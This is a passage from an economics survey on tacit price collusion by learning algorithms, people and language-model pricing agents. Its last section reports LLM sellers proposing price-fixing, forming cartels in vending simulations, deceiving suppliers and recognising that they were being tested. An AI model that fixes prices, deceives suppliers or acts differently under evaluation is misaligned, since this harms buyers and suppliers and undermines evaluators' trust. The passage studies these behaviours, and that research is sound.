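How people respond to a machine may depend partly on whether their belief about its abilities points to a particular action. In the guessing game, both reasoning and cooperation lead to a choice of zero. In a market for a share with a known value, a rational opponent won't overpay. In a pricing game, however, a rational competitor might undercut you today or keep prices high in the hope that you will too. Some sellers could then respond to the algorithm by lowering their price and others by raising it, with little effect on the average price.

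The other is feedback. Sellers who meet repeatedly can watch a competitor's prices and respond to them, so it soon matters less who sets them. The students in the guessing game chose once against the models and saw no result. Traders in an asset market do see prices, but whether they profit from buying above fundamental value depends on what others will pay later, which they still have to guess.

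No experiment has tested these explanations directly. If feedback is the reason, the gap between choices against people and against models should shrink when people play the guessing game for several rounds and see the results after each. Barak and Costa-Gomes leave repeated play with feedback for future research.

### The missing market

No published experiment appears to have had people and current language models trade in the same asset market. Henning and colleagues studied them in separate markets, while Ouyang and Sui and Saxena and colleagues ran markets with only models. The evidence on how people trade with machines therefore comes from experiments with simpler programs.

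Results from separate markets of people and models can't show how a mixed market would behave, because the two would respond to each other. Gemini 3 Flash formed no bubbles on its own but joined those of Qwen3-14B, so it might also join a bubble that people had started. But people who expect a model to price the asset correctly might not start one.

Farjam and Kirchkamp's three versions would also work for this experiment, with a language model in place of their program. Participants wouldn't need a word cloud, since most have used a chatbot and have their own opinion of what it can do. Those opinions probably change as people use newer models, so the researchers would have to measure them in the same session.

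## Tacit collusion between sellers: people, learning algorithms and mixed markets

Prices can also stay high without a bubble. When a few sellers compete for the same buyers, each may keep its price up because it expects the others to retaliate if it charges less. If the sellers have not agreed to do this, economists call it tacit collusion.

### When a high price is collusion

A supracompetitive price is one above the level that competition in a single round would produce. Such a price doesn't prove collusion, because the sellers may not have discovered that undercutting would raise their profits. When sellers collude, undercutting raises a seller's profit for one round but lowers it overall, because the other sellers punish it.

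How long high prices last depends on why sellers charge them. A seller that charges too much by mistake can lose customers to a smarter competitor, so its owner has a reason to replace the person or algorithm that sets the price. But if rivals punish undercutting enough to make it unprofitable, even a smart competitor will keep its price high.

Early work on algorithms did not separate collusion from a failure to learn. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak let Q-learning algorithms choose how much to produce. The algorithms held back output, which raised prices, and the researchers called this collusion. But output fell even further when the algorithms had no memory of earlier rounds and so couldn't punish anyone. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) suspect that those algorithms had failed to learn the best strategy. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*,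 was the first to show clearly that pricing algorithms can learn to punish undercutting without being told to, and most later work builds on it.

Some researchers use "collusion" more loosely. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), for example, applies "algorithmic collusion" to any supracompetitive prices that algorithms set. Competition law is concerned more narrowly with whether the sellers communicated. Clark and Ershov explain in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023) that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not break the law in most countries, even if the software ends up colluding.

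### A market with 60 buyers

Several experiments use the same market. In each round, 60 computerised buyers want one unit each and will pay up to 4. The sellers have no costs, and each chooses a whole-number price from 0 to 5. All the buyers go to the seller with the lowest price, and sellers who tie share the buyers equally.

| Prices in a round | Profit with two sellers | Profit with three sellers |
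|---|---|---|
| Everyone charges 4 | 120 each | 80 each |
| One seller charges 3, the rest charge 4 | 180 for the undercutter, 0 for the other | 180 for the undercutter, 0 for the others |
| Everyone charges 1 | 30 each | 20 each |

In a single round, a price of 4 is not stable because either seller could earn 180 by undercutting the other. A price of 1 is a Nash equilibrium because a seller who charged more would sell nothing and one who charged 0 would earn nothing. With two sellers, 0 and 2 are also equilibria, but researchers use 1 as the competitive benchmark.

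Repetition makes punishment possible. Suppose that if a seller undercuts, everyone charges 1 in the next round and then returns to 4. Let d be the weight a seller puts on next round's profit compared with this round's. If there is a 95% chance of another round, for example, d is 0.95. With two sellers, undercutting changes profits in only two rounds:

- A seller who stays at 4 earns 120 + 120d.
- A seller who undercuts earns 180 + 30d.

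In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) used this market to study whether sellers choose to hand over their pricing. They also derive the condition for this punishment to work. A seller who undercuts earns 60 more now but 90 less in the next round. Staying at 4 is therefore at least as good if 120 + 120d ≥ 180 + 30d, so d must be at least 2/3. With d at 0.95, a seller who stays at 4 earns 234 over the two rounds, and one who undercuts earns 208.50.

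The same punishment fails with three sellers. The condition becomes 80 + 80d ≥ 180 + 20d, so d would have to be at least 5/3, which would mean caring more about the next round than about this one. Undercutting gains 100, because the undercutter takes the buyers of two competitors, but a round of punishment costs only 60. With d at 0.95, two rounds of punishment would be enough, because they cost about 111 after discounting.

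### How an algorithm learns to punish

A Q-learning algorithm in this market keeps a table with one row for every combination of prices in the previous round and one column for every price it could charge now. With two sellers, the table has 36 rows and 6 columns, or 216 entries. Each entry estimates the total profit from charging that price now and the best available prices afterwards. Later profits count for less, as with d above.

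After each round, the algorithm updates the one entry it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

- s is the state, meaning the prices that all sellers charged in the previous round.
- a is the price that the algorithm has just charged.
- π is the profit it earned from that price.
- s′ is the new state, made up of the prices in the round just played.
- max Q(s′, a′) is the largest entry in the row for the new state.
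- δ is the weight on the next round, the same quantity as d above.
- α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much one experience changes the entry.

Suppose that both sellers have been charging 4, δ is 0.95 and α is 0.1. Earning 120 in every round is worth 120/(1 − 0.95) = 2,400, which the algorithm's table correctly lists for a price of 4. But the entry for a price of 3 is too high, at 2,500, so the algorithm undercuts and earns 180.

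Suppose the largest entry in the row for the new state is 2,310, the value of pricing at 1 for one round and then returning permanently to 4 (30 + 0.95 × 2,400). The updated entry for undercutting is 0.9 × 2,500 + 0.1 × (180 + 0.95 × 2,310) = 2,487.45, which is still higher than the 2,400 for staying at 4. If nothing else in the table changes, it takes 16 such updates for the entry to fall below 2,400.

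The algorithm also has to try prices that look bad to find out whether its estimates are wrong. It therefore chooses prices at random at first, then does so less and less often. Its competitor is learning at the same time, so the consequences of a price keep changing until both algorithms have nearly stopped experimenting.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

In *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, Werner (2025) ran 10 million simulations of this market with two Q-learning sellers and another 10 million with three, varying the learning rate and how quickly random experimentation faded. Training ended once the best price in every row of each algorithm's table had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds.

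The most successful algorithms with two sellers all learned the same rule:

- If everyone charged 4 in the last round, charge 4.
- If everyone charged 1 in the last round, charge 4.
- In nearly all other cases, charge 1.

This is a version of win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that Nowak and Sigmund made popular in 1993 for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. A player repeats what has worked and changes what hasn't. If two sellers follow the rule and one of them charges 3 by accident, the market recovers in two rounds:

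| Round | Seller A charges | Seller B charges | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 3 (by accident) | 4 | 180 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 120 | 120 |

Economic theory often uses a harsher strategy called grim trigger, under which one price cut ends cooperation for good. None of Werner's algorithms learned it. Calvano and colleagues never saw it either. They think this is probably because algorithms that experiment at random will sooner or later undercut each other, and grim trigger would then trap both in a price war. Tit-for-tat, which copies a competitor's last move, also recovers badly from accidents, because two sellers using it can keep taking turns to undercut each other.

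In all the simulations with two sellers, about a third of the algorithms learned some form of win-stay, lose-shift. With three sellers, only 4% did, and 53% learned to charge the competitive price whatever happened. Among the 100 best performers with three sellers, 37% learned some form of win-stay, lose-shift and 53% learned longer punishments, which fits the calculation that one round of punishment is not enough. Most of these longer punishments each appeared in only one group of algorithms that had trained together, so they might not work against other sellers.

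### Testing for punishment

Calvano and colleagues had used a more realistic market, in which the two sellers' products differ and a small price cut attracts only some of the competitor's customers. Each algorithm chose among 15 prices, so its table had 3,375 entries. They measured profit on a scale from 0%, the competitive level, to 100%, the monopoly level. After training, the algorithms' profits reached 70 to 90%, depending on the learning settings.

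To test whether this was collusion, the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single round and watched how its competitor reacted. In the most common case, both algorithms had settled on a price of 1.78, and the competitor responded by cutting its own to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back over five to seven rounds. With later profits discounted, a forced cut usually reduced the undercutter's total profit by 3 to 4%, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

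After being forced to make a small price cut, the algorithm cut its price again as soon as it was free to choose, even though its competitor's last price was still high. This makes sense if the algorithm has learned that a price war follows a cut. A system that only drifts back to its usual price would not cut again.

The researchers also removed the conditions that make collusion possible. Algorithms without memory earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. When the weight on the next round was cut from 0.95 to 0.35, the profit measure fell from over 80% to 16%, and rounding in the list of prices could account for up to 12 of those 16 points. The algorithms therefore learned to compete when punishment could not work, which makes it unlikely that the high prices in the main simulations were just a failure to learn.

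Extra sellers weakened the collusion but didn't end it. The profit measure fell from 85% with two sellers to 64% with three and 56% with four. Extra sellers also make learning harder, because the tables grow to about 50,000 entries with three sellers and more than 750,000 with four. With more time to experiment, three algorithms reached about 75%.

### People and algorithms in the same market

People also keep prices high without an agreement, so none of this shows that algorithms collude more than people do. Werner compared the two in the market with 60 buyers. Werner recruited 313 participants through the University of Düsseldorf for the experiment, which ran online in 2021. Each participant played three games, which lasted 25, 17 and 11 rounds, with new competitors in each game. They didn't know these lengths in advance, only that each round had a 95% chance of being followed by another.

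For the mixed markets, Werner chose the algorithm that scored best on a measure combining profit with how well it responded to the other algorithms. It followed the win-stay, lose-shift rule and did not learn any further. Participants knew which sellers were algorithms but not their strategy. As in Farjam and Kirchkamp's asset market, the algorithm's profits went to a person who made no decisions.

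Werner ran five combinations with people and used 1,000 simulations for each algorithm-only market. The table gives the average market price over all three games, where 1 is the competitive price and 4 is the monopoly price.

| Sellers | Average price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person, one algorithm | 2.61 |
| Two algorithms | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people, one algorithm | 1.32 |
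| One person, two algorithms | 2.48 |
| Three algorithms | 2.26 |

With two sellers, replacing one person with an algorithm did not significantly change the price, but replacing both raised it almost to the monopoly level. Prices between two people stayed well below that level, even in their third game, when the average was 2.84.

Three people got better at keeping prices high, raising their average price from 1.57 in the first game to 1.95 in the second and 2.40 in the third. By then they were doing as well as three algorithms, although they had practised for only 53 rounds and the algorithms had trained for more than 100,000.

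The figure of 2.26 for three algorithms, however, is an average over many groups of algorithms that trained separately, and most of them did not learn the rule that Werner used in the mixed markets. Three copies of the chosen algorithm would stay at 4 for as long as nobody disturbed them. The average is therefore a poor guide to a market in which all three sellers buy the same successful product.

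### Why one algorithm lowered prices among three sellers

The lowest average price, 1.32, came from two people and one algorithm. The difference from three people is borderline (p = 0.07), with only seven independent groups on each side, but the rule that the algorithm followed offers a convincing explanation. Suppose that the two people are Vera and Paul, and that Paul starts by undercutting:

| Round | Vera | Paul | Algorithm | Market price |
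|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In round 3, both people try to raise the price together, but the algorithm charges 1 because the prices in round 2 were neither all 4 nor all 1. High prices can return only if Vera and Paul both charge 1 in one round and both charge 4 in the next. They could complete this sequence in round 5, but neither charges 4. Vera charges 4 in round 6, one round too late. The two can't talk to each other and don't know the algorithm's rule, so they would have to discover the sequence independently and at the same time. Some pairs managed it, but most ended up charging 1.

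A person who faces two algorithms has no other person to coordinate with, and can bring all three sellers back to the monopoly price by charging 1 once and then 4. This is probably why the average rose to 2.48, although these markets also varied a lot.

The person can also earn more by undercutting the two algorithms than by cooperating. The algorithms return to 4 after every round in which everyone charged 1, so someone who alternates between 3 and 1 earns 180 and 20 in turn. That averages 100 a round, compared with 80 for always charging 4. Against a single algorithm, alternating earns 180 and 30, an average of 105, which is less than the 120 from cooperating. As before, one round of punishment deters undercutting in a market of two sellers but not in a market of three.

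Werner estimated how many people used each strategy in their last game:

| Strategy | Against one algorithm | Against two algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Always charge 4 | 61% | 48% |
| Always charge 1 | 10% | 22% |
| Alternate between 3 and 1 | 29% | 29% |
| Alternate between 2 and 1 | 0% | 2% |

The estimates are rough, with standard errors of about 10 percentage points for the main strategies, but they suggest that people responded only partly to the incentives. People used the trick as often against one algorithm, where it loses money, as against two, where it is profitable. Many people who faced two algorithms cooperated although they could have earned more, and about a fifth always charged 1, which earns less than either cooperating or using the trick.

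Werner ran further sessions in which one person faced two algorithms that used longer and more complicated punishments, which made cooperating the person's best strategy. Even so, prices in all three games were lower than when the algorithms played win-stay, lose-shift. Presumably people couldn't work out what the algorithms were doing, so they didn't understand what caused the punishments and weren't deterred by them.

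The algorithm in these experiments had stopped learning, so the experiments can't show how people and algorithms would adapt to each other. A University of Passau experiment, described in the AEA RCT Registry, a register of economic experiments, is designed to test this. Its Q-learning seller keeps learning while it competes with a person for 30 minutes.

### A tit-for-tat seller

A different algorithm had the opposite effect in a market with three sellers. In Normann and Sternberg (2021), *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, 309 participants in Düsseldorf and Bonn chose either a high or a low price. Each seller earned 800 if all three chose the high price and 480 if all three chose the low price. A seller who alone chose the low price earned 1,440, and the other two earned nothing.

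In half of the markets, an algorithm replaced one of the people. It followed a version of tit-for-tat, starting with the high price and then responding to what its two competitors had chosen in the previous round. It chose the high price if both of them had, chose it half the time if only one had, and chose the low price if neither had.

Normann and Sternberg told some participants whether one of the sellers was an algorithm, and told others only that there was a 50% chance that one was. The table gives the percentage of high-price choices in rounds 6 to 19, averaged over three games.

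| Sellers | Participants unsure | Participants certain |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 18.7 | 26.2 |
| Two people and the algorithm | 33.7 | 28.2 |

Overall, the algorithm significantly increased the number of high prices from the second game on. Knowing about the algorithm made no significant difference, a result the previous section contrasted with the evidence from asset markets.

That result is weaker than it sounds. The algorithm added 15 percentage points when participants were unsure, but only 2 when they were certain, which could easily be due to chance. Normann and Sternberg had expected people to trust an algorithm less, and so cooperate less, when they knew about it. The averages fit this prediction, but with only four sessions in each of the four conditions, the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect.

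At the end of the experiment, participants who were unsure whether an algorithm had taken part guessed how likely it was. Their average guess was 58% if they had played only with people and 46% if they had played with the algorithm. They seem to have blamed a machine when cooperation failed, although the algorithm made cooperation more common.

The algorithm's owner earned less than the other two sellers. The algorithm always started with the high price, so its owner earned nothing in the first round if either competitor chose the low one. It also continued to choose the high price half the time when one competitor was undercutting. All the sellers in these markets earned more on average than sellers in markets of only people, but each would have preferred a competitor to own the algorithm.

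Tit-for-tat probably succeeded where win-stay, lose-shift failed because it didn't need both people to act at the same time. If Vera alone returned to the high price, the algorithm had an even chance of joining her in the next round. The algorithm in Werner's market would have charged 1. Another possible reason is that Normann and Sternberg's participants had only one high price to choose from, so they didn't have to find out whether the others were aiming for 3 or 4. The two experiments differ in both respects, so we can't tell which difference mattered more. Either way, the effect of adding an algorithm to a market depends on the algorithm.

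### German petrol stations

Outside the laboratory, the best-known evidence comes from petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The stations must report their prices publicly, so researchers and competitors can follow them closely, but nobody publishes a list of the stations that use the software.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, therefore inferred which stations had adopted algorithmic pricing from sudden changes in their pricing. Clark and Ershov, who co-wrote the paper, explain that the team measured how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to changes in the oil price and in the weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test,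 mostly in the summer of 2017.

Stations that adopt the software may differ from the others in ways that also affect their profits. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that adoption often depends on support from the brand's headquarters rather than on local conditions.

They estimate that adoption raised profit margins by about 15% on average, but not at stations with no competitor nearby. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because better forecasts of demand should have helped isolated stations too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software. According to Clark and Ershov, margins in those markets were almost 40% higher than in markets where no station had adopted it.

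In markets where all the stations had adopted, a station also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. Fast matching takes away the reward for undercutting, since the undercutter has little time to win customers. A competitive seller might also match price cuts, so matching alone would not show collusion, but combined with higher margins it is fairly good evidence of collusion.

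The German results agree with Werner's for two sellers, as prices rose only when both used an algorithm. They agree less closely for three. Margins in Germany didn't rise when only some of the stations had adopted an algorithm, whereas in Werner's experiment the average price was about the same with one person and two algorithms as with three algorithms.

The German study can't show how the software works or whether competing stations bought it from the same supplier. If they did, the software might keep prices high by sharing information between stations, without any algorithm having to learn punishment by trial and error. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of the software to find out.

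### Is Q-learning too slow and too simple?

With typical settings, Calvano and colleagues' algorithms needed 850,000 rounds to finish learning. If a seller changes its price every hour, as German petrol stations do on average, that would take 97 years. Q-learning is slow because it updates one entry at a time and treats prices as unrelated, so it learns nothing about a price of 1.70 from charging 1.71. An algorithm also can't learn to collude while its competitor chooses prices at random, because a random competitor doesn't punish price cuts.

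Critics add that few sellers may be using Q-learning. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, finds little evidence that Q-learning is important in real pricing. The review also cites work in which collusion broke down once algorithms left their training environment, and other work in which Q-learning sellers did not collude if they kept experimenting enough.

The usual answer to the problem of speed is to train the algorithm in a simulation before putting it on the market, as Werner did, so that training takes only computing time. But on the market the algorithm will meet competitors it did not train with. In Werner's experiments, two algorithms that had trained together charged 3.97, while even the best algorithm charged no more with a person than two people did with each other.

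Werner also argues that firms do use such methods. Researchers at the retailer Alibaba have described a pricing system based on a form of Q-learning, and a Chinese budget hotel group uses a related method for its discounts. In a survey of pricing tools for sellers on sites such as Amazon, the suppliers of 27% of the tools claimed that their product learns by itself, while 44% of the tools used simpler methods such as fixed rules.

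Newer algorithms learn faster. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested a method called soft actor-critic in Calvano and colleagues' market. It uses neural networks instead of a table, so each result also changes its estimates for similar prices, and it experiments more where it is less certain. It reached prices above the competitive level within 50,000 rounds, or about six years if prices change every hour.

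The collusion was weaker, though, with profits about 30% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, compared with 85% for Q-learning. Sellers who picked prices at random would reach about 40%, so the profits alone are not evidence of skill, just as high efficiency in a double auction is not. Forced price cuts provide better evidence, and they were unprofitable in 36% of Frick's tests.

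Even that figure is hard to interpret. The share was 41% after 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the competitive level and undercutting would have gained little. It then fell to 29% at 30,000 rounds before rising to 36%, a change that could be due to chance. Where undercutting failed, Frick found clear punishment and a gradual return to high prices. In most of the other cases, undercutting was profitable, but the gain was typically only a few hundredths of a percent, so a competitor would have had almost no reason to try it.

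Sellers may be able to sustain high prices without punishment. Another modern method that Frick tried, proximal policy optimisation, got more than 80% of the way to monopoly profits in about 5,000 rounds, or seven months of hourly prices, by charging high prices whatever its competitor did. By the definition at the start of this section, that is a mistake rather than collusion, but buyers would pay just as much until someone took advantage of it. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) finds that Q-learning sellers can also get stuck at high prices permanently without punishment, and warns that tests based on forced price cuts would miss this. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) attributes such prices to commitment, because a firm that deploys an algorithm ties itself to a way of responding that its competitors can adapt to.

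The objection that real systems are simple may also offer limited reassurance, because Normann and Sternberg's algorithm raised prices without learning. Normann and colleagues point out that a firm could write the win-stay, lose-shift rule directly in a few lines. An algorithm needs years of trial and error only if it has to learn the rule itself.

It is unclear why a firm would adopt such an algorithm. Den Boer and others argue that a competitor could exploit a Q-learning algorithm while it is still learning, so choosing one may be a bad decision. Frick's simulations start with firms that have already made that choice. Algorithms that have finished learning, or never had to learn, can also put their owners at a disadvantage. In Normann and Sternberg's study, the algorithm's owner earned less than the two sellers who set their own prices.

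## Collusion among language-model agents

Unlike a Q-learning seller, a language model does not need long training in the market, because it has learned about competition and price wars from its training data. Its owner steers it with written instructions, so a change of wording can change its prices. If the market has a message channel, the model can also propose a deal to its competitors.

### Two sellers with notebooks

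Most later work builds on an experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). The experiment used Calvano and colleagues' market, in which two sellers offer slightly different products. Each unit costs 1 to produce. The competitive price is 1.47, and the monopoly price, which maximises joint profit, is 1.92.

The researchers first tested five models in a market without a competitor. Only GPT-4 found the best price, which it did in all three of its runs, so the main experiment used it. Each run lasted 300 rounds. In every round, each agent received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds. It wasn't told how demand depended on prices, or that its competitor was a program.

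A language model keeps no memory between calls, so each agent wrote itself two notes, one with plans and one with insights, and read them in the next round. In further runs without a competitor, agents found the best price 12 times out of 12 with their notes and only 6 times out of 12 without them.

All the agents had the same top priority, to maximise profit in the long run, and all were told to explore different prices. The instructions differed only in what came next:

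- The profit version told the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability.
- The undercutting version suggested trying risky or aggressive options, and pointed out that charging less than the competitor usually sells more.

Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets with each version and averaged prices over the last 50 rounds. The undercutting version produced an average price of 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels. The profit version produced significantly higher prices, sometimes above 1.92, and profits close to the monopoly level. Neither version mentioned cooperation, retaliation or price wars.

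The undercutting version is somewhat leading because it hints at competing, but it gave the agents no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the profit version whether charging less usually sells more, the agents said yes in all 20 trials. The wording seems to have changed what the agents focused on.

Fish and colleagues also told agents given the undercutting version that earlier profits are better than later ones. In theory, this should have lowered prices by making future punishment less of a deterrent. But the average price stayed at 1.69, and the agents' plans were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars. It is therefore hard to predict an instruction's effect on prices from its wording.

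### Did the agents fear a price war?

The agents' plans contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war, nearly always as something to avoid. These sentences were more common with the profit version. To test whether they affected prices, Fish and colleagues restarted the runs from an early round and replaced the agent's plan with a sentence from another run, such as advice to avoid drastic price cuts because they could start a price war. They also deleted the agent's insights, then let it choose a price again.

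Across 3,024 such tests, the price rose by an average of 0.039, a little less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly levels. Plans to undercut the competitor lowered it by 0.038. The notes therefore influence prices. The test is weaker evidence about the effect of fearing a price war, because each implanted sentence that mentioned one also advised against cutting prices or undercutting. A sentence with that advice but no mention of a price war would have separated the effect of the fear from that of the advice.

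Fear of a price war is justified only if competitors retaliate, and the sellers hardly did. Fish and colleagues estimate that when one seller cut its price by 0.10, the other's next price was about 0.01 lower with the profit version and 0.002 lower with the undercutting version.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and one cuts its price to 1.70. Under the market's demand formula, its profit rises from 32.7 to 35.5 a round. If it stays at 1.70, the estimates for the profit version imply that its competitor will gradually lower its price to about 1.78, and the undercutter will still earn 34.5 a round. These estimates are averages and could miss a harsh response to a rare, deep cut, but they suggest that undercutting was profitable.

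The high prices may therefore not have been collusion under the strict definition in the previous section. But Fish and colleagues use the term for any prices above the competitive level that learning algorithms reach without being designed to.

Fish and colleagues also paired an agent that had the profit version with one that had the undercutting version. The agent with the undercutting version charged less and earned more.

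### Newer models and more sellers

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit version. The average price was 1.79, still well above the competitive level. Each seller earned 27.2 a round, compared with 22.3 at the competitive price and 33.8 at the monopoly price. Two sellers who always charged 1.79 would have earned 32.5 each, so prices must have differed widely between sellers, rounds or runs.

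Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit version again led to higher prices than the undercutting version, but only about 5% of its runs ended above the monopoly price. The undercutting version's average price was below the competitive level, so the study replicated the effect of wording but not the finding that both versions produce supracompetitive prices.

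In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of sellers run by DeepSeek-R1. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. Some differences between two sellers also weakened collusion. The markup fell to 10% when one seller pursued only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less access to data on its competitor's prices. It stayed at 21% when one seller used a smaller model.

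Four sellers can still keep prices high with some models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four cheap models set prices in a four-seller market, with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-5 nano. Lee ran 20 markets of 200 rounds for each combination of sellers. The profit measure is again 0% at the competitive level and 100% at the monopoly level, with a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05.

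| Sellers | Profit measure | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 |

The GPT agents earned low profits without competing. In most of their markets, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers bought nothing. In four of the 20 Gemini markets, prices got stuck at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the agents in these markets described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

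Copies of the same model easily agreed on a price. Gemini agents opened at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds and mostly settled. After that, Gemini and Claude agents lowered their own price in response to a new undercut only about a fifth of the time. As with GPT-4, punishment seems too rare to explain the high prices. In the mixed markets, sellers who charged slightly less than the others benefited because their rivals rarely punished them. DeepSeek agents earned more than Claude agents, which earned more than the Gemini agents that had kept prices up.

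Whether agents keep prices high also depends on how a firm connects the model to the market. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), sellers offered identical products, so the cheapest got all the customers. Agents that set a price every round after reading the full price history could keep prices high. Other agents read a summary of the history and, every 25 rounds, gave each possible price a probability, which a program then used to draw their prices at random. When these agents competed with each other, prices moved towards the competitive level.

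### Sellers that can send messages

The sellers described so far could not talk to each other. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a blog post about models from 2025, describes auctions in which sellers could. Three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds, and each trade was priced at the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's ask. The agents' goal was to maximise total profit. They could send messages, but the prompt did not suggest a use for them.

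Many of the sellers used the messages to fix prices. One proposed that all three ask 63 in the next round and that nobody undercut. Others arranged to take turns making the best trade. OpenAI's o3 read the records and rated each game for illegality on a scale up to 10. The share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

These scores are hard to interpret. The judge, o3, was also one of the models being judged, with 51%. It gave 9 out of 10 to a Claude Opus 4 seller that had arranged to ask 40 while a buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at 52. Buyers and sellers routinely agree on prices, and doing so doesn't make them a cartel. The post shows that the models readily propose price-fixing, but it doesn't compare prices or profits with those in games without messages, so it doesn't show how much buyers lose as a result.

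*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) compared ten sessions in which sellers could message each other with ten in which they couldn't. Five GPT-4.1 sellers valued each lot of metal at $80, and five buyers valued it at $100. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds.

| | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Average trade price | $90.52 | $87.71 |
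| Sellers' total profit | $451 | $613 |

Messages led sellers to coordinate more and to ask for higher, more similar prices. However, the differences in the table could be due to chance, and sellers' profits were, if anything, lower with messages. Dividing profit by the average margin suggests that sellers made roughly 43 of a possible 150 trades per session with messages and 79 without, probably because sellers with messages asked for more than buyers would pay.

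With five buyers and five sellers, this market balances at any price from $80 to $100, just as the invented market with Anna and Rosa balanced at any price from $6 to $8. Agrawal and colleagues use $90 as the competitive price, but a trade at $90.52 is still within the range and so is not supracompetitive in the usual sense.

Pressure from management had a much larger effect. When the prompt included a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission agents that failed to maintain healthy margins, the average price rose to $96. It stayed there even when the sellers knew an overseer was reading their messages. But the chief executive's message also said management was tracking the average price of each agent's trades, so the agents may simply have been doing what they thought management wanted.

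Messages may mainly speed up coordination. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two simulations in which sellers reached a price of 15. In one they agreed on it in the first turn, and in the other they gradually raised their prices to it over ten turns.

### Competing vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, has them run simulated vending machines for a year. In the arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. The results vary from one model to the next:

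- In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, as Futurism reported.
- In May, Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier models, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).
- Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price-fixing when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* adds that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation.
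- In September, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four arena games without colluding, although all three deceived their suppliers (Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026)).

Four games are too few to show that newer models have stopped colluding. The cartels that did form were not always stable. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a July test in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol then lowered its price to $2.14, and Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

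Models may also behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the vending simulation, recalled from the published paper how the simulation calculates demand, and suspected that customers' complaints were exam questions.

### More collusive than people?

People also raise prices when they can communicate. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) cites a 2012 experiment by Fonseca and Normann in which communication helped people keep colluding even where reasoning strictly backward from the last round would lead them to compete. A language model that proposes a minimum price therefore behaves as people do in the same situation.

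Without communication, how people compare with agents depends on the number of sellers and the model. Two people in Werner's market kept the price about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels, as did two GPT-4 agents with the undercutting version. Three people raised it only 29% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Lee's four Claude agents raised it 80% of the way, but the four DeepSeek agents managed only 24%, and one agent of each kind 11%. These markets had different rules and lengths, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. None of these experiments put people and language models in the same market, with and without messages, as a proper test would.

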